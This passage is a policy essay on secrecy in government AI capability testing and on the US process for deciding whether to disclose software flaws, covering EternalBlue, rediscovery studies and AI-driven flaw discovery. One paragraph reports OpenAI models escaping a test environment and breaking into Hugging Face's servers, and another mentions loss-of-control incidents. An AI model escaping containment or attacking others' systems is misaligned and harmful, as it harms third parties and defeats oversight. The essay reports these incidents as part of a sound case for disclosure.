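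The public is also losing a source of information about AI models. In late 2024 the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published reports on their tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including the methods they used. In June 2026 the administration told CAISI, the American institute's successor, to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). CAISI's civilian scientists may still do the same work, but other researchers will have a harder time learning from it.

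The Pentagon's new secrecy extends to the names and roles of its AI officials. By late November, the Super Intelligence Office's website listed only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy, Andy Mapes, though earlier versions had named others. Vincent asked who now directed the Maven Smart System. An anonymous source said that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury, whose appointment the Pentagon had announced in August, no longer held the job. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm this, name a successor or describe the office's structure.

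Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that who runs Maven "isn't a minor detail". He and others said that contractors, Congress and the troops who use the software need to know who is accountable for it. Frequent reorganisation may explain some of the gaps, and the source said that several senior posts were empty. But users of a targeting system might want to know about those vacancies too.

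### Who has asked, and what they got

The most persistent request has come from Protect Democracy, a nonprofit. On 7 August it asked four agencies for the framework, the names of the companies and "trusted partners" taking part, and the legal basis for the arrangement. It sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. In its *Complaint* (2026), Protect Democracy stressed that it wanted the unclassified rules and terms that the government had already shown to selected companies, not the classified test or threshold.

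The first reply came quickly from the White House science office, which released 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The pages showed little except that the president's science adviser and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

In September the two sides agreed to narrow the request. On 30 October the government said it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives the reasons, which the table summarises.

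| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cyber information, and protection for internal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Protection for internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same cyber law, and commercial confidentiality |

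The national security exemption applies only to information that officials have properly classified. Using it here seems inconsistent with the August statement that the framework was unclassified, unless officials classified some or all of it later, which the rules sometimes allow. The government also named the draft order as its record of the legal authority for the framework. If that is the best record it has, the framework may have no firmer legal basis than the president's general powers, but nobody outside the government can tell without the order's text.

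Gold reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) that more than two dozen organisations had also urged the White House to publish its AI framework. In October two Democratic senators asked officials about the industry's influence on it (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). The administration had still not released the framework when it answered the lawsuit at the end of that month.

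Some of this secrecy is commercial rather than military. The government says it identified the trusted partners from confidential customer lists, which a company might want to protect even if AI were not treated as a military matter. Citing national security makes the material harder to obtain, because judges usually defer to officials about what would harm it.

### What secrecy costs

An AI model's test results depend on how testers run the test. The same model may fail to break into a computer on its first attempt and succeed on its fiftieth, or succeed only with better tools. If the NSA's testers set up the task badly, they could conclude that a dangerous model is safe. Other researchers normally catch such mistakes by repeating the test, but they cannot repeat a classified one. Only reviewers with clearances could check it, and they would probably come from agencies that share many of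 the same assumptions.

Developers have a similar problem. The government normally gives security clearances only to US citizens, and AI companies employ many researchers from abroad. Most of their American researchers have no clearance either. Hickok (2026) warned in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that developers without clearance might not know how their own models scored. A team could train a model without knowing that it was close to the threshold, and an executive who did know might not be allowed to say which ability had caused concern. Officials can reduce this problem by sharing an unclassified summary at their discretion, but no published rule specifies when they must.

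Hickok also points out that the order does not require an unclassified report to Congress or give GAO a role. By comparison, regulators that approve drugs or set safety rules for cars publish at least some of their criteria, and courts or independent experts can later examine the records.

Secrecy also puts the people who defend American networks at a disadvantage. Hickok notes that many cybersecurity professionals at companies that run critical services will not know the results, though they would have to deal with the attacks a dangerous model made possible. Hayden wanted to inform much the same group in 2011.

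Secrecy also limits what people learn from accidents. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied this problem in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with US nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, for example, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an apparent intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order to launch nuclear-armed fighters. An officer had to drive onto the runway and flash the car's lights to stop them.

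Sagan tested two theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology. According to one, careful organisations can become extremely reliable by building in backups and learning from their errors. According to the other, serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that have complicated interactions between their parts and leave little time to correct a mistake. Sagan found more support for the second, partly because military organisations often failed to learn. People who feared blame wrote misleading reports, and secrecy prevented units from learning what others facing the same risks had discovered.

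False warnings of nuclear attack are an example. Also in October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba because a test tape was simulating one just as a satellite came into view. In November 1979, someone at the main US warning centre made a similar mistake, and a training exercise appeared on live screens as a Soviet attack. That time the press soon found out, Congress investigated, and the Air Force built a separate place to run such tests. The comparison is only suggestive, because the warning system and its computers had changed a great deal in 17 years. Sagan treated secrecy as one of several obstacles to learning.

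A recent incident shows that AI developers can disclose failures much faster than the military has. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on how its safeguards had failed. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day. According to Protect Democracy, they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 700 AI agents had taken part in the attack. Other developers could therefore start looking for the same weakness within about six weeks of the attack. The Pentagon took two years to disclose the 2008 breach of its networks, and Sagan was piecing together the events of 1962 three decades later.

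Protect Democracy complains that the government has not joined this exchange. Researchers trying to prevent another escape cannot tell whether the official review tests for that kind of failure, or whether their own precautions conflict with the review. If a similar accident happened during classified testing, the few people who knew about it might fix their own system but be unable to warn anyone else.

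Companies are not reliably open either, so removing military secrecy would leave a good deal of commercial secrecy in place. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups in telling Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. The groups asked for mandatory, independent and transparent evaluations. OpenAI's report was voluntary, and it concerned an attack on another company, which would have been hard to hide.

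### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep some of this information secret, including the test questions. Publishing the questions would inflate later models' scores and let a developer train a model to fail those particular tasks while keeping its general hacking ability. Hickok, who is otherwise critical of the order, accepts that a public test could help adversaries work out which attack methods the government can and cannot detect.

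This argument is strong for keeping the test questions secret but weaker for everything else. Schools keep exam papers secret beforehand but still publish the syllabus and the pass mark. Publishing the threshold would carry some risk, because developers could aim just below it, but honest developers would know when to call the government. Publishing the names of the officials responsible for the test would not affect its validity.

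A more general problem is that some safety information is dangerous to publish. To test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators need difficult questions with correct answers, which would also be useful to an attacker. An accident report can do similar damage if it explains how a safeguard failed before anyone has fixed it. In such cases, delaying or editing the release protects the public better than publishing everything immediately. Openness may also encourage racing, since in one formal model, developers take fewer risks when they know less about their rivals' progress.

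Some tests require classified information. Under US law, information about the design of nuclear weapons is generally secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private laboratory. An AI company therefore cannot lawfully assemble a good set of answers for checking a model by itself, and its staff may not recognise a dangerous answer.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The company made a model available in a top secret computing environment, where government specialists could question it freely and judge whether its replies would help someone build a bomb.

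The two organisations then built a classifier, a program that separates worrying nuclear conversations, such as someone asking how to build a weapon, from harmless ones, such as a student asking how a reactor works. Because the NNSA could not share its secrets with Anthropic, it wrote a list of warning signs that the company's staff could read without seeing the classified material. Anthropic did not want to give the agency its users' conversations, so it tested the classifier on artificial ones. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier had been about 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests and that the company had begun using it on real conversations.

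Outsiders cannot fully check that claim. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that if a model had never seen sensitive nuclear data, its failure to reveal any would be little evidence of how thorough the tests were. But she could make that objection because Anthropic had published who did the testing, roughly how it worked and the results, while the NNSA kept the weapons physics secret. The administration could do the same with its cyber test by classifying the questions and publishing the rules, the scores and the names of those in charge.

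## How the US government decides whether to disclose a software flaw

Unpatched software flaws affect the public more directly than any other secret governments keep about cyberspace. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make a computer do something its owner did not intend. A flaw that the software's maker does not know about has no patch, and is called a zero-day vulnerability because the maker has had zero days to fix it. A government that finds one can use it to break into a foreign ministry's computers, or disclose it to the maker so it can be patched. It usually cannot do both for long, because the ministry and American hospitals often run the same software, and a patch would protect both.

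### The argument among programmers

Programmers were arguing about whom to tell about software flaws long before the Pentagon called cyberspace a military domain. In November 1988 a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, spread across much of the early internet. The Pentagon's research agency responded by setting up the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. People who found flaws reported them privately to the center, the center told the software's maker, and the public heard nothing until a fix was ready. Critics complained that companies could take as long as they liked to fix a flaw, since customers didn't know about it and so couldn't object.

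From 1993, many of the critics posted full details of flaws, sometimes with working attack code, on a public mailing list called Bugtraq. Publication shamed companies into acting and let network administrators protect themselves, but it also informed criminals of the flaws at the same time. After the Code Red worm attacked Microsoft's web servers in 2001, Scott Culp, who managed the company's security response, called the practice "information anarchy".

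Most of the industry eventually settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker about a flaw privately and the details come out on a set date whether or not a patch is ready. The CERT center set its deadline at 45 days in 2000. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, has allowed 90 days. Reason's *The Economics of Software-Vulnerability Sales* describes publication as the team's way of shaming slow companies. Project Zero's deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*.

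Coordinating disclosure takes a lot of work. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (Sridhar, Householder et al., 2021) analysed the records of 434,000 emails that had passed through the CERT center since 1993. In July 2026 the civilian cyber defence agency, CISA, published advice on how to run a disclosure programme, which it wrote with the NSA and partners from Japan, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

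Everyone in the programmers' argument wanted flaws fixed eventually. The NSA, which helped to write that advice, sometimes wants a flaw to stay open.

### How the government's process began

The NSA had weighed internally for years whether to disclose the flaws it found or keep them secret. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) says some flaws looked so dangerous that the agency's own hackers wanted to tell the software's maker. Jason Healey is a Columbia University researcher who once worked on cyber policy at the White House, and Michael Daniel was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser.

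The government-wide procedure for deciding whether to disclose flaws grew out of planning for offensive cyber operations. In January 2008, President George W. Bush signed a secret directive that launched the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative. Most of the initiative dealt with defending federal networks, but one part required departments to plan how they would coordinate offensive capabilities and use them to defend American systems. Officials working on that plan saw that some agencies would be collecting flaws that other agencies needed fixed. They recommended a common way to settle such conflicts, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). In Washington, an "equity" is an agency's stake in a decision.

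The U.S. government's written policy, *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015), took effect in February 2010. Officials classified it as secret, and the public saw a heavily redacted copy only in 2015, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for it. The policy covers both hardware and software, including industrial control systems. It applies to flaws that the government or its contractors discover and to those that companies or allies report to the government.

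Between 2010 and 2013 the agencies largely failed to follow it, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Daniel told the newsletter that the NSA reviewed the flaws it found but did not pass them up to the National Security Council, where the president's advisers coordinate security policy. The NSA, which most wanted to use the flaws, therefore also decided whether to keep them secret.

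### Heartbleed and the 2017 charter

In December 2013, Obama's post-Snowden review group recommended that the government normally get zero-days patched quickly. It would let an agency briefly use one for high-priority intelligence in rare cases, after a senior review by every department concerned. The White House then revived the dormant Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) but set no limit on how long an agency could keep a flaw.

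The public learned about the process because of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that encrypted as much as two-thirds of web traffic. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim it was much longer, and receive whatever was stored next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. The flaw had been in the code since 2012. In spring 2014, a Google researcher and the Finnish security firm Codenomicon found it independently within days of each other.

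Bloomberg News, citing anonymous sources, reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it to spy. Nobody has publicly confirmed the report, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied it. To support its denial, ODNI revealed that the government had a formal process "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities", but did not mention that agencies had ignored much of that process until recently. Later that month Daniel published the questions he wanted agencies to answer before they kept a flaw secret, such as how widely the software was used and how likely others were to find the flaw.

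On 15 November 2017, the Trump administration published a new charter that put the National Security Council in charge. The Washington Times (2017) linked the timing to growing concern about government hacking tools that had leaked and then been used in large attacks. According to Zero Day, the 2010 policy had emphasised the government's interests, whereas the new charter favoured disclosure unless an agency could show a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, police work or national security.

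### The charter, step by step

An agency must submit a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known, along with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The NSA, which acts as the secretariat, circulates the submission and the recommendation.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the flaw with a recommendation | The agency that has it | As soon as practicable |
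| Notify the other members | The NSA, as secretariat | One business day |
| Agree or object | Any member with a stake | Five business days |
| Try to settle an objection | Specialists from the agencies involved | Seven business days |
| Decide, by vote if necessary | Equities Review Board | At its monthly meeting, or sooner |
| Tell the maker, if the decision is to disclose | The agency that submitted the flaw | Seven business days, where possible |
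| Reconsider a decision to keep the flaw | The board | Every year |

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, the Treasury, Energy, Commerce, the CIA, the ODNI and the Office of Management and Budget. Several have reasons both to disclose flaws and to keep them secret. The Defense Department's representatives include Cyber Command and both the spying and defensive sides of the NSA. The Justice Department includes the FBI, which investigates hackers and sometimes hacks suspects. No company, hospital or consumer group has a seat, an omission that civil liberties groups also criticized in the 2010 policy when they were eventually able to read it.

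Members weigh four sets of considerations, which the charter lists without giving any formula for combining them:

- how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch;
- how useful the flaw is for intelligence, police work or military operations, and whether agencies have another way to get the same result;
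- how companies would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw;
- how other countries would react.

Risk to the public is particularly hard to estimate. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to judge it, because other firms build its code into medical devices, banking machines and many other products without telling the company. A member that wants a flaw fixed therefore has to argue without a count of the machines at risk, while an agency that wants to keep the flaw secret can cite specific intelligence it has collected.

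Besides disclosing a flaw or staying silent, the board can warn selected organisations, restrict how agencies use the flaw or tip off the maker indirectly. A member that loses a vote can appeal within the National Security Council system. If an agency learns that criminals or a foreign government are exploiting a flaw the board had decided to keep secret, members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

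An agency need not submit a flaw to the board if it bought the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government on similar terms. It must still report the flaw to the board's chair and tell the other members how many flaws it has excluded. Sellers ask for these agreements when they hope to sell the same flaw to other customers, so the exemption covers flaws that several buyers may already have, which are among the most dangerous to leave unfixed.

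The FBI used a similar gap in 2016, when it paid an outside company to unlock the iPhone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The bureau then said it had bought only the right to use the tool and did not know enough about the underlying flaw to submit it for review.

The 2010 policy required no report to Congress or the public. The 2017 charter provided for an annual report with an unclassified summary, and a defence act of December 2019 made reporting compulsory. The ODNI must give the intelligence committees a classified report each year, with a public appendix stating how many flaws the agencies disclosed and how many of those the makers patched. Reporting is the only part of the process set by law, so a president can rewrite the rest, though the administration has to notify the committees.

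### What the published figures leave out

Officials have long said that the government discloses more than 90 percent of the flaws it reviews. Without the total number reviewed, that percentage gives little idea of how many flaws the government keeps secret. It also doesn't show how quickly agencies disclose flaws. An agency could use one for years before disclosing it, and it would still count toward the 90 percent.

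By early 2025 the government had published figures for only one year. In fiscal 2023 it disclosed 39 flaws, according to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Agencies had submitted 29 of them for the first time, and the board had previously decided to keep the other ten secret. The point of disclosing a flaw is to get it fixed, but ODNI listed the number of patched flaws as unknown because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

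The 29 new disclosures could reflect very different policies. If they were 90 percent of the new submissions, the agencies kept about three flaws, and if they were half, the agencies kept 29. Neither calculation includes flaws exempt from review. Senator Ron Wyden, who published the appendix, has asked for more information. His office told Zero Day that the public does not know how often agencies with hackers outvote those that defend networks, and that even the classified reports are inadequate for oversight.

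The ten older flaws may be the most informative part of the appendix. Moussouris infers that each time the board reviewed them before 2023, it concluded that the risk had not grown enough to justify disclosing them. If the board later chose disclosure because someone else had started using them, outsiders would have a rare measure of how often that happens to flaws the government actually holds. The ODNI did not say why the board changed its decision or how long the agencies had kept the flaws.

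The US government probably holds fewer undisclosed flaws than many people assume. In 2016 Healey estimated that the NSA had "several dozen" usable zero-days, CyberScoop reported. That would be consistent with a high rate of disclosure, but the estimate is an outsider's and is now ten years old.

### EternalBlue

The best-known failure involved a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files over a network. The NSA wrote an exploit for it called EternalBlue, a program that could use the flaw to take over a computer without its user clicking on anything. Former officials later said that the NSA had used it for more than five years. *A Loaded God Complex*, a Northwestern University law journal article, quotes a remark that the exploit "netted some of the very best counterterrorism intelligence" the agency received.

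In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish stolen NSA tools. The first batch contained 15 exploits, including several for apparently unknown flaws in Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet security products that American companies used (Healey, 2016, *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*). Early in 2017 the NSA warned Microsoft about the Windows flaw that another of the stolen tools, EternalBlue, exploited. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

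On 12 May, attackers released WannaCry, a worm that spread using EternalBlue, encrypted the files on each computer and demanded a ransom. The American and British governments later identified the attackers as North Korean. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted roughly a third of hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments, and the government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage run to several billion dollars. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, limited the damage when he found a web address in the code that worked as an off switch.

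NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Once inside a company, it spread using EternalBlue and another stolen NSA exploit, along with passwords it collected from infected machines. It resembled ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It soon spread far beyond Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and the White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

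Microsoft's patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry appeared, so many of the victims could have protected themselves. Some organisations are slow to install any patch, and earlier disclosure would not have saved all of them. But if the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, users would have had five years to install the patch, and the Shadow Brokers would have published an exploit for a flaw that had long been fixed. The case for earlier disclosure is weaker for NotPetya, which could use stolen passwords to reach patched computers.

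The government has not said whether the board ever reviewed this flaw. If the NSA had been using it for more than five years by early 2017, the agency must have found it in 2012 or earlier, when, by Daniel's account, the wider process was not working. EternalBlue may therefore be better evidence about the years when the NSA decided alone than about the VEP.

The thefts also changed the debate. Marshall Erwin of Mozilla, a former intelligence analyst, told The Cipher Brief that people had mostly discussed the chance that someone else would discover the same flaw independently. A thief, however, can steal information about many flaws at once, along with finished tools for exploiting them.

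### How often others find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure independent discovery. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon (2017) presented research she did with Andy Bogart at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. A private group of vulnerability researchers, which RAND called BUSBY, gave them data on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. RAND treated BUSBY as a stand-in for a government's hackers and checked which of the flaws behind its exploits had become public.

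To calculate a yearly rate, the researchers divided the period into 365-day intervals. At the end of each, they counted the flaws that others had found and published, and removed them from the stock before starting the next. The median loss was 5.7 percent a year. With 90-day intervals it was 0.87 percent per interval, and over the whole 14 years it was 40 percent.

RAND also estimated that flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Because many flaws were still secret when the study ended, RAND used Kaplan-Meier analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

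These results don't fully agree, because at a steady 5.7 percent a year, losing a quarter of the flaws would take almost five years rather than 18 months. Part of the difference may be that a median gives little weight to the worst years. A flaw can also disappear when the maker rewrites the code without noticing the mistake. Either way, the yearly risk for a newly found flaw may be higher than 5.7 percent.

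In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used public and company records of flaws reported to software makers, nearly all of them of high or critical severity. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two independent parties had reported it.

| Software | Flaws | Found more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
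| Android (phone system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are corrected figures from October 2017. The first version, in July, put the rediscovery rate at 15 to 20 percent a year, as The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported. Herr and colleagues then found that some apparent duplicates in the Chrome data came from Google's own automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. They also dropped the July abstract's estimate that rediscovery of flaws kept secret by the US government might account for up to one-third of all zero-days detected in use each year.

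Much of the gap between the studies comes from the kind of flaw each one counted. BUSBY's researchers looked for flaws they could turn into exploits, and about 60 percent of the flaws they found were in closed-source software. Chrome, Firefox and Android are mostly open source, and many people test them with similar automated tools, so two people are more likely to find the same flaw. Herr and colleagues also counted overlaps between any two finders, while RAND counted only overlaps between BUSBY's private stock and what became public.

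Both studies probably miss some rediscoveries. Once a patch is out, nobody has much reason to report the flaw again, so Herr and colleagues could observe each flaw for only a short time. RAND could not detect anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of the government worry most about foreign spies who do this.

Neither sample is the NSA's own stock of flaws. The flaws in RAND's sample are more like the ones a government would keep, but the sample is small and other researchers cannot check it. Herr and colleagues published their data but conceded that they could not make strong claims about flaws held by intelligence agencies. RAND's 5.7 percent is a reasonable starting estimate for those flaws, though it may well be too low.

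### What the rates mean over several years

Even a low yearly rate adds up if an agency keeps a flaw for a long time. Suppose that the chance of someone else finding it in any one year is p. The chance that nobody does is then 1 − p in one year and (1 − p)^t over t years, so the chance that somebody finds it within t years is:

1 − (1 − p)^t

| Yearly chance | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
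|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 6% | 25% | 44% |
| 15% (low end of the July 2017 range) | 15% | 56% | 80% |

The formula assumes that the chance of rediscovery stays the same every year. In the Chrome and Android data, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within about a month of the first report, and the rate then levelled off. Easy flaws are likely to be found again quickly, so one that has survived for three years may be hard to find. The ten-year figure for the 15 percent rate is therefore probably too high.

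An agency can honestly describe each flaw it holds as fairly safe and still expect other people to discover some of them every year. If it holds 50 flaws and each has a 5.7 percent annual chance of rediscovery, it should expect others to find about three a year. The chance that they find at least one in a year is 1 − (0.943)^50, or about 95 percent, if the discoveries are independent.

### Keeping flaws or disclosing them

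Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017 and a former head of the NSA's hacking unit, argued when he published the charter that the government needed to keep some flaws secret to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017). Even critics accept part of this argument. Herr and Schneier (2017) wrote in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* that a modern intelligence agency must have access to some flaws, because its targets use phones and computers like everyone else. Rivals are also unlikely to disclose their flaws if the United States discloses its own, and China requires companies to report theirs to the government.

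Ablon's results provide a more technical argument for keeping flaws secret. If others rarely find the same flaws, this could be because software contains so many that fixing one leaves attackers with plenty more, or because these flaws are so hard to find that leaving one open does little harm. In both cases, disclosure protects people less than it seems to. But Ablon also gave the opposing view, that any chance of rediscovery may be too high. How much risk is acceptable depends on the software. A 5.7 percent risk is hard to defend for Windows but may be acceptable for a radio that only a foreign army uses.

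The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* notes that even mature military and intelligence hacking teams mainly use flaws that are already public. This supports arguments both for and against disclosing more flaws. The NSA could presumably give up some zero-days and still do much of its work. But if other attackers also rely on public flaws, faster patching would protect the public more than a few extra disclosures would.

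Supporters of disclosure reply that agencies have underestimated the danger. The Century Foundation argued that the VEP was not working, because criminals can steal or discover the flaws the government keeps secret. Herr told CyberScoop that if the rediscovery rate was as high as his study had found, agencies should keep fewer flaws secret or examine them more aggressively. *A Loaded God Complex* argues that the executive branch has no constitutional authority to withhold zero-days on its own.

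The strongest argument for disclosure by default is that keeping a flaw secret benefits some people and harms others. The NSA got the intelligence from EternalBlue, while English hospitals and a Danish shipping company suffered much of the damage and had no say in the decision. Because the risk grows the longer an agency keeps a flaw, a firm time limit would probably help more than further refinements to the first vote. The 2013 review group wanted agencies to use zero-days only briefly, but the charter doesn't limit how many times the board can renew its yearly decision to keep one.

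### How much domain framing explains

Intelligence agencies kept flaws secret before anyone called cyberspace a military domain. Codebreakers have always kept quiet about weaknesses in an enemy's cipher, and before 2008 the NSA was already weighing whether to disclose flaws it found. The FBI bought a way to unlock an iPhone for police work rather than military use. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) took effect three months before Cyber Command began operating.

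The United Kingdom's electronic spy agency, GCHQ, published an account of its own equities process in 2018. GCHQ runs the process itself and normally favours disclosure, but it makes exceptions for intelligence purposes. This suggests that an intelligence agency that hacks foreign computers will keep some flaws secret whether or not the armed forces are involved.

A change in the technology market probably matters more than the "military domain" label. During the Cold War, the Soviet armed forces mostly used their own equipment, so the NSA could exploit a weakness in it without endangering many Americans. Today the United States and its adversaries buy software from the same companies, so the same flaws expose both. The Pentagon's 2006 cyber strategy had already warned about such shared risks.

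Treating cyberspace as a military domain gave the government more reasons to keep software flaws secret. A spy values a flaw for the information it provides now, while a military planner may also want to save an unused one for a war that might never happen. Cyber Command and the NSA, which are led by the same officer, both take part in the board's decisions. Cyber Command's strategy of persistent engagement also needs a steady supply of ways into foreign networks.

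The same planning may also have helped defenders, because it produced a procedure in which departments such as Commerce and Homeland Security could at least object, which they could not do when the NSA decided alone. The government keeps secret the voting records that would show whether Cyber Command regularly argues for keeping flaws that the NSA's spies would have disclosed.

Healey told Zero Day that the disclosure rate was one of the few ways a president could "set the dial" between defence and offence, and that he could easily imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default. He and Daniel now want to change the process because they expect AI to uncover a flood of new flaws.

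## Disclosure when AI finds the flaws, and when the flaws are in AI

The flood of flaws that worries Healey and Daniel had already started when they wrote about it in September 2026. On 7 April that year, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it thought no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

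By 22 May the model had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. A Microsoft manager told engineers in mid-May that they were in "a mad dash" to keep up, according to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished. In April alone the model had found 90 critical bugs in SharePoint, the company's collaboration software.

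### From finding to patch

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. The model lists candidates, meaning every distinct crash or suspected flaw. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem, rates its severity and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without this check, sometimes at their request.

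| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The May figures for reports and patches come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a mailing list for open-source security. The later figures come from the dashboard itself, where Anthropic (2026) counts the findings of all its Claude models. The firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November and confirmed 94 percent of them. That rate overstates the model's performance slightly, because it includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. Almost two-thirds of the reports went out without an outside check.

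Finding flaws is now easier than fixing them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. They were already dealing with many worthless bug reports that other people had generated with AI.

Outsiders have had trouble checking the figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, could find only 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, although Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. He also found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of the flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3 percent those ratings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about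 vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat his count. According to *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic lowered three of its totals in the November update after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates.

None of this casts much doubt on the basic result, since Mozilla and Microsoft were checking their own code. But it means the number of serious flaws is probably well below the number the model rates as serious, and people still have to sort them.

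### Attackers read patches too

The effects appear in industry-wide figures. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. Publicly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, as Greig (2026) reported in *Google*. Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Half of the flaws AI discovered let an attacker run code on somebody else's machine, according to Markovic (2026) in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*.

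Google found that attackers behind the rise in attacks were mostly exploiting flaws that already had patches, rather than new zero-days. A patch shows which lines of code were wrong, and Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare the code before and after the patch and work out the flaw.

When the NSA tells a company about a flaw, criminals can also learn about the flaw from the resulting patch, which complicates the case for disclosure. They may have a working attack before most users have installed the patch. Disclosure still protects people who update promptly, and the flaw can't be permanently fixed without it. But a hospital that takes three months to install a patch may be in more danger during those months than it was when only the NSA knew about the flaw.

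### What this does to the equities process

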